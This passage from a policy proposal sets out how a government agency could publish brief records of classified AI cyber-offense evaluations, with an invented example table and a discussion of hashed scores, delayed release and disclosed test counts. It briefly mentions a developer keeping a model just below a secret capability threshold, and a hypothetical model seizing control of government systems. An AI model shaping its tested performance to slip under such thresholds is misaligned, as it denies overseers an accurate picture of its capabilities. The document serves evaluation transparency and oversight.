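An agency could publish a short record of each classified test without releasing the tasks or logs. The example entries here are invented.

| Item | Example entry | Objection | How to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task types | Finding flaws in practice programs, with source code; attacking simulated networks, starting with a password | Shows which products the agency studies | Use broad categories and name no products |
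| Number of tasks | 60 | Suggests how much the agency invests in testing | Round the number |
| Attempts | 10 per task, up to 8 hours each | Shows how long the agency expects an attack to take | Give the limit for the test, not for real operations |
| Human baseline | Experts solved 45 of the 60 tasks within a day | Shows how good the agency's own hackers are | Test outside contractors |
| Safeguards | Off | Shows criminals what they could gain by getting around them | Companies and UK AISI already publish such results |
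| Score range | 40 to 60 percent of attempts succeeded | Shows adversaries how strong or weak the AI is | Use wide ranges, and delay the scores of the agency's own systems |

These entries cover most of the five facts needed to interpret a result, because the entry for task types includes the starting access and the entry for attempts includes the time limit. The agency would only have to record any human help as well.

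The score range is the most sensitive item, but how sensitive depends on whose system the agency tested. An adversary can already learn a good deal about GPT-6 Astra from UK AISI's published results, so it would learn little more from a range published by the NSA. A wide range would also make it hard for a developer to keep a model just below the secret threshold. The case against publishing the range is much stronger if the agency combined a model with the agency's own exploits and scaffold, because no published test covers that combination. The agency could then publish the other five items with a hash of the score, and reveal the score itself on a stated date.

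The record is least suitable for tests on real government systems. If Mythos took control of 60 to 80 percent of the classified systems in a test, foreign spies would learn from the published range that the systems were worth attacking. The government could reasonably wait to publish it until the flaws were fixed. A hash published now would still stop officials from rewriting the result in the meantime.

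An agency could also publish records only for the tests that suited it. To prevent this, it would have to announce how many tests it ran each year, including those whose records it withheld. If it announced 20 tests and published 12 records, outsiders would know that eight were missing and could work out how much they might change the overall results. The total would be hard to exploit, since it identifies no model, target or flaw.
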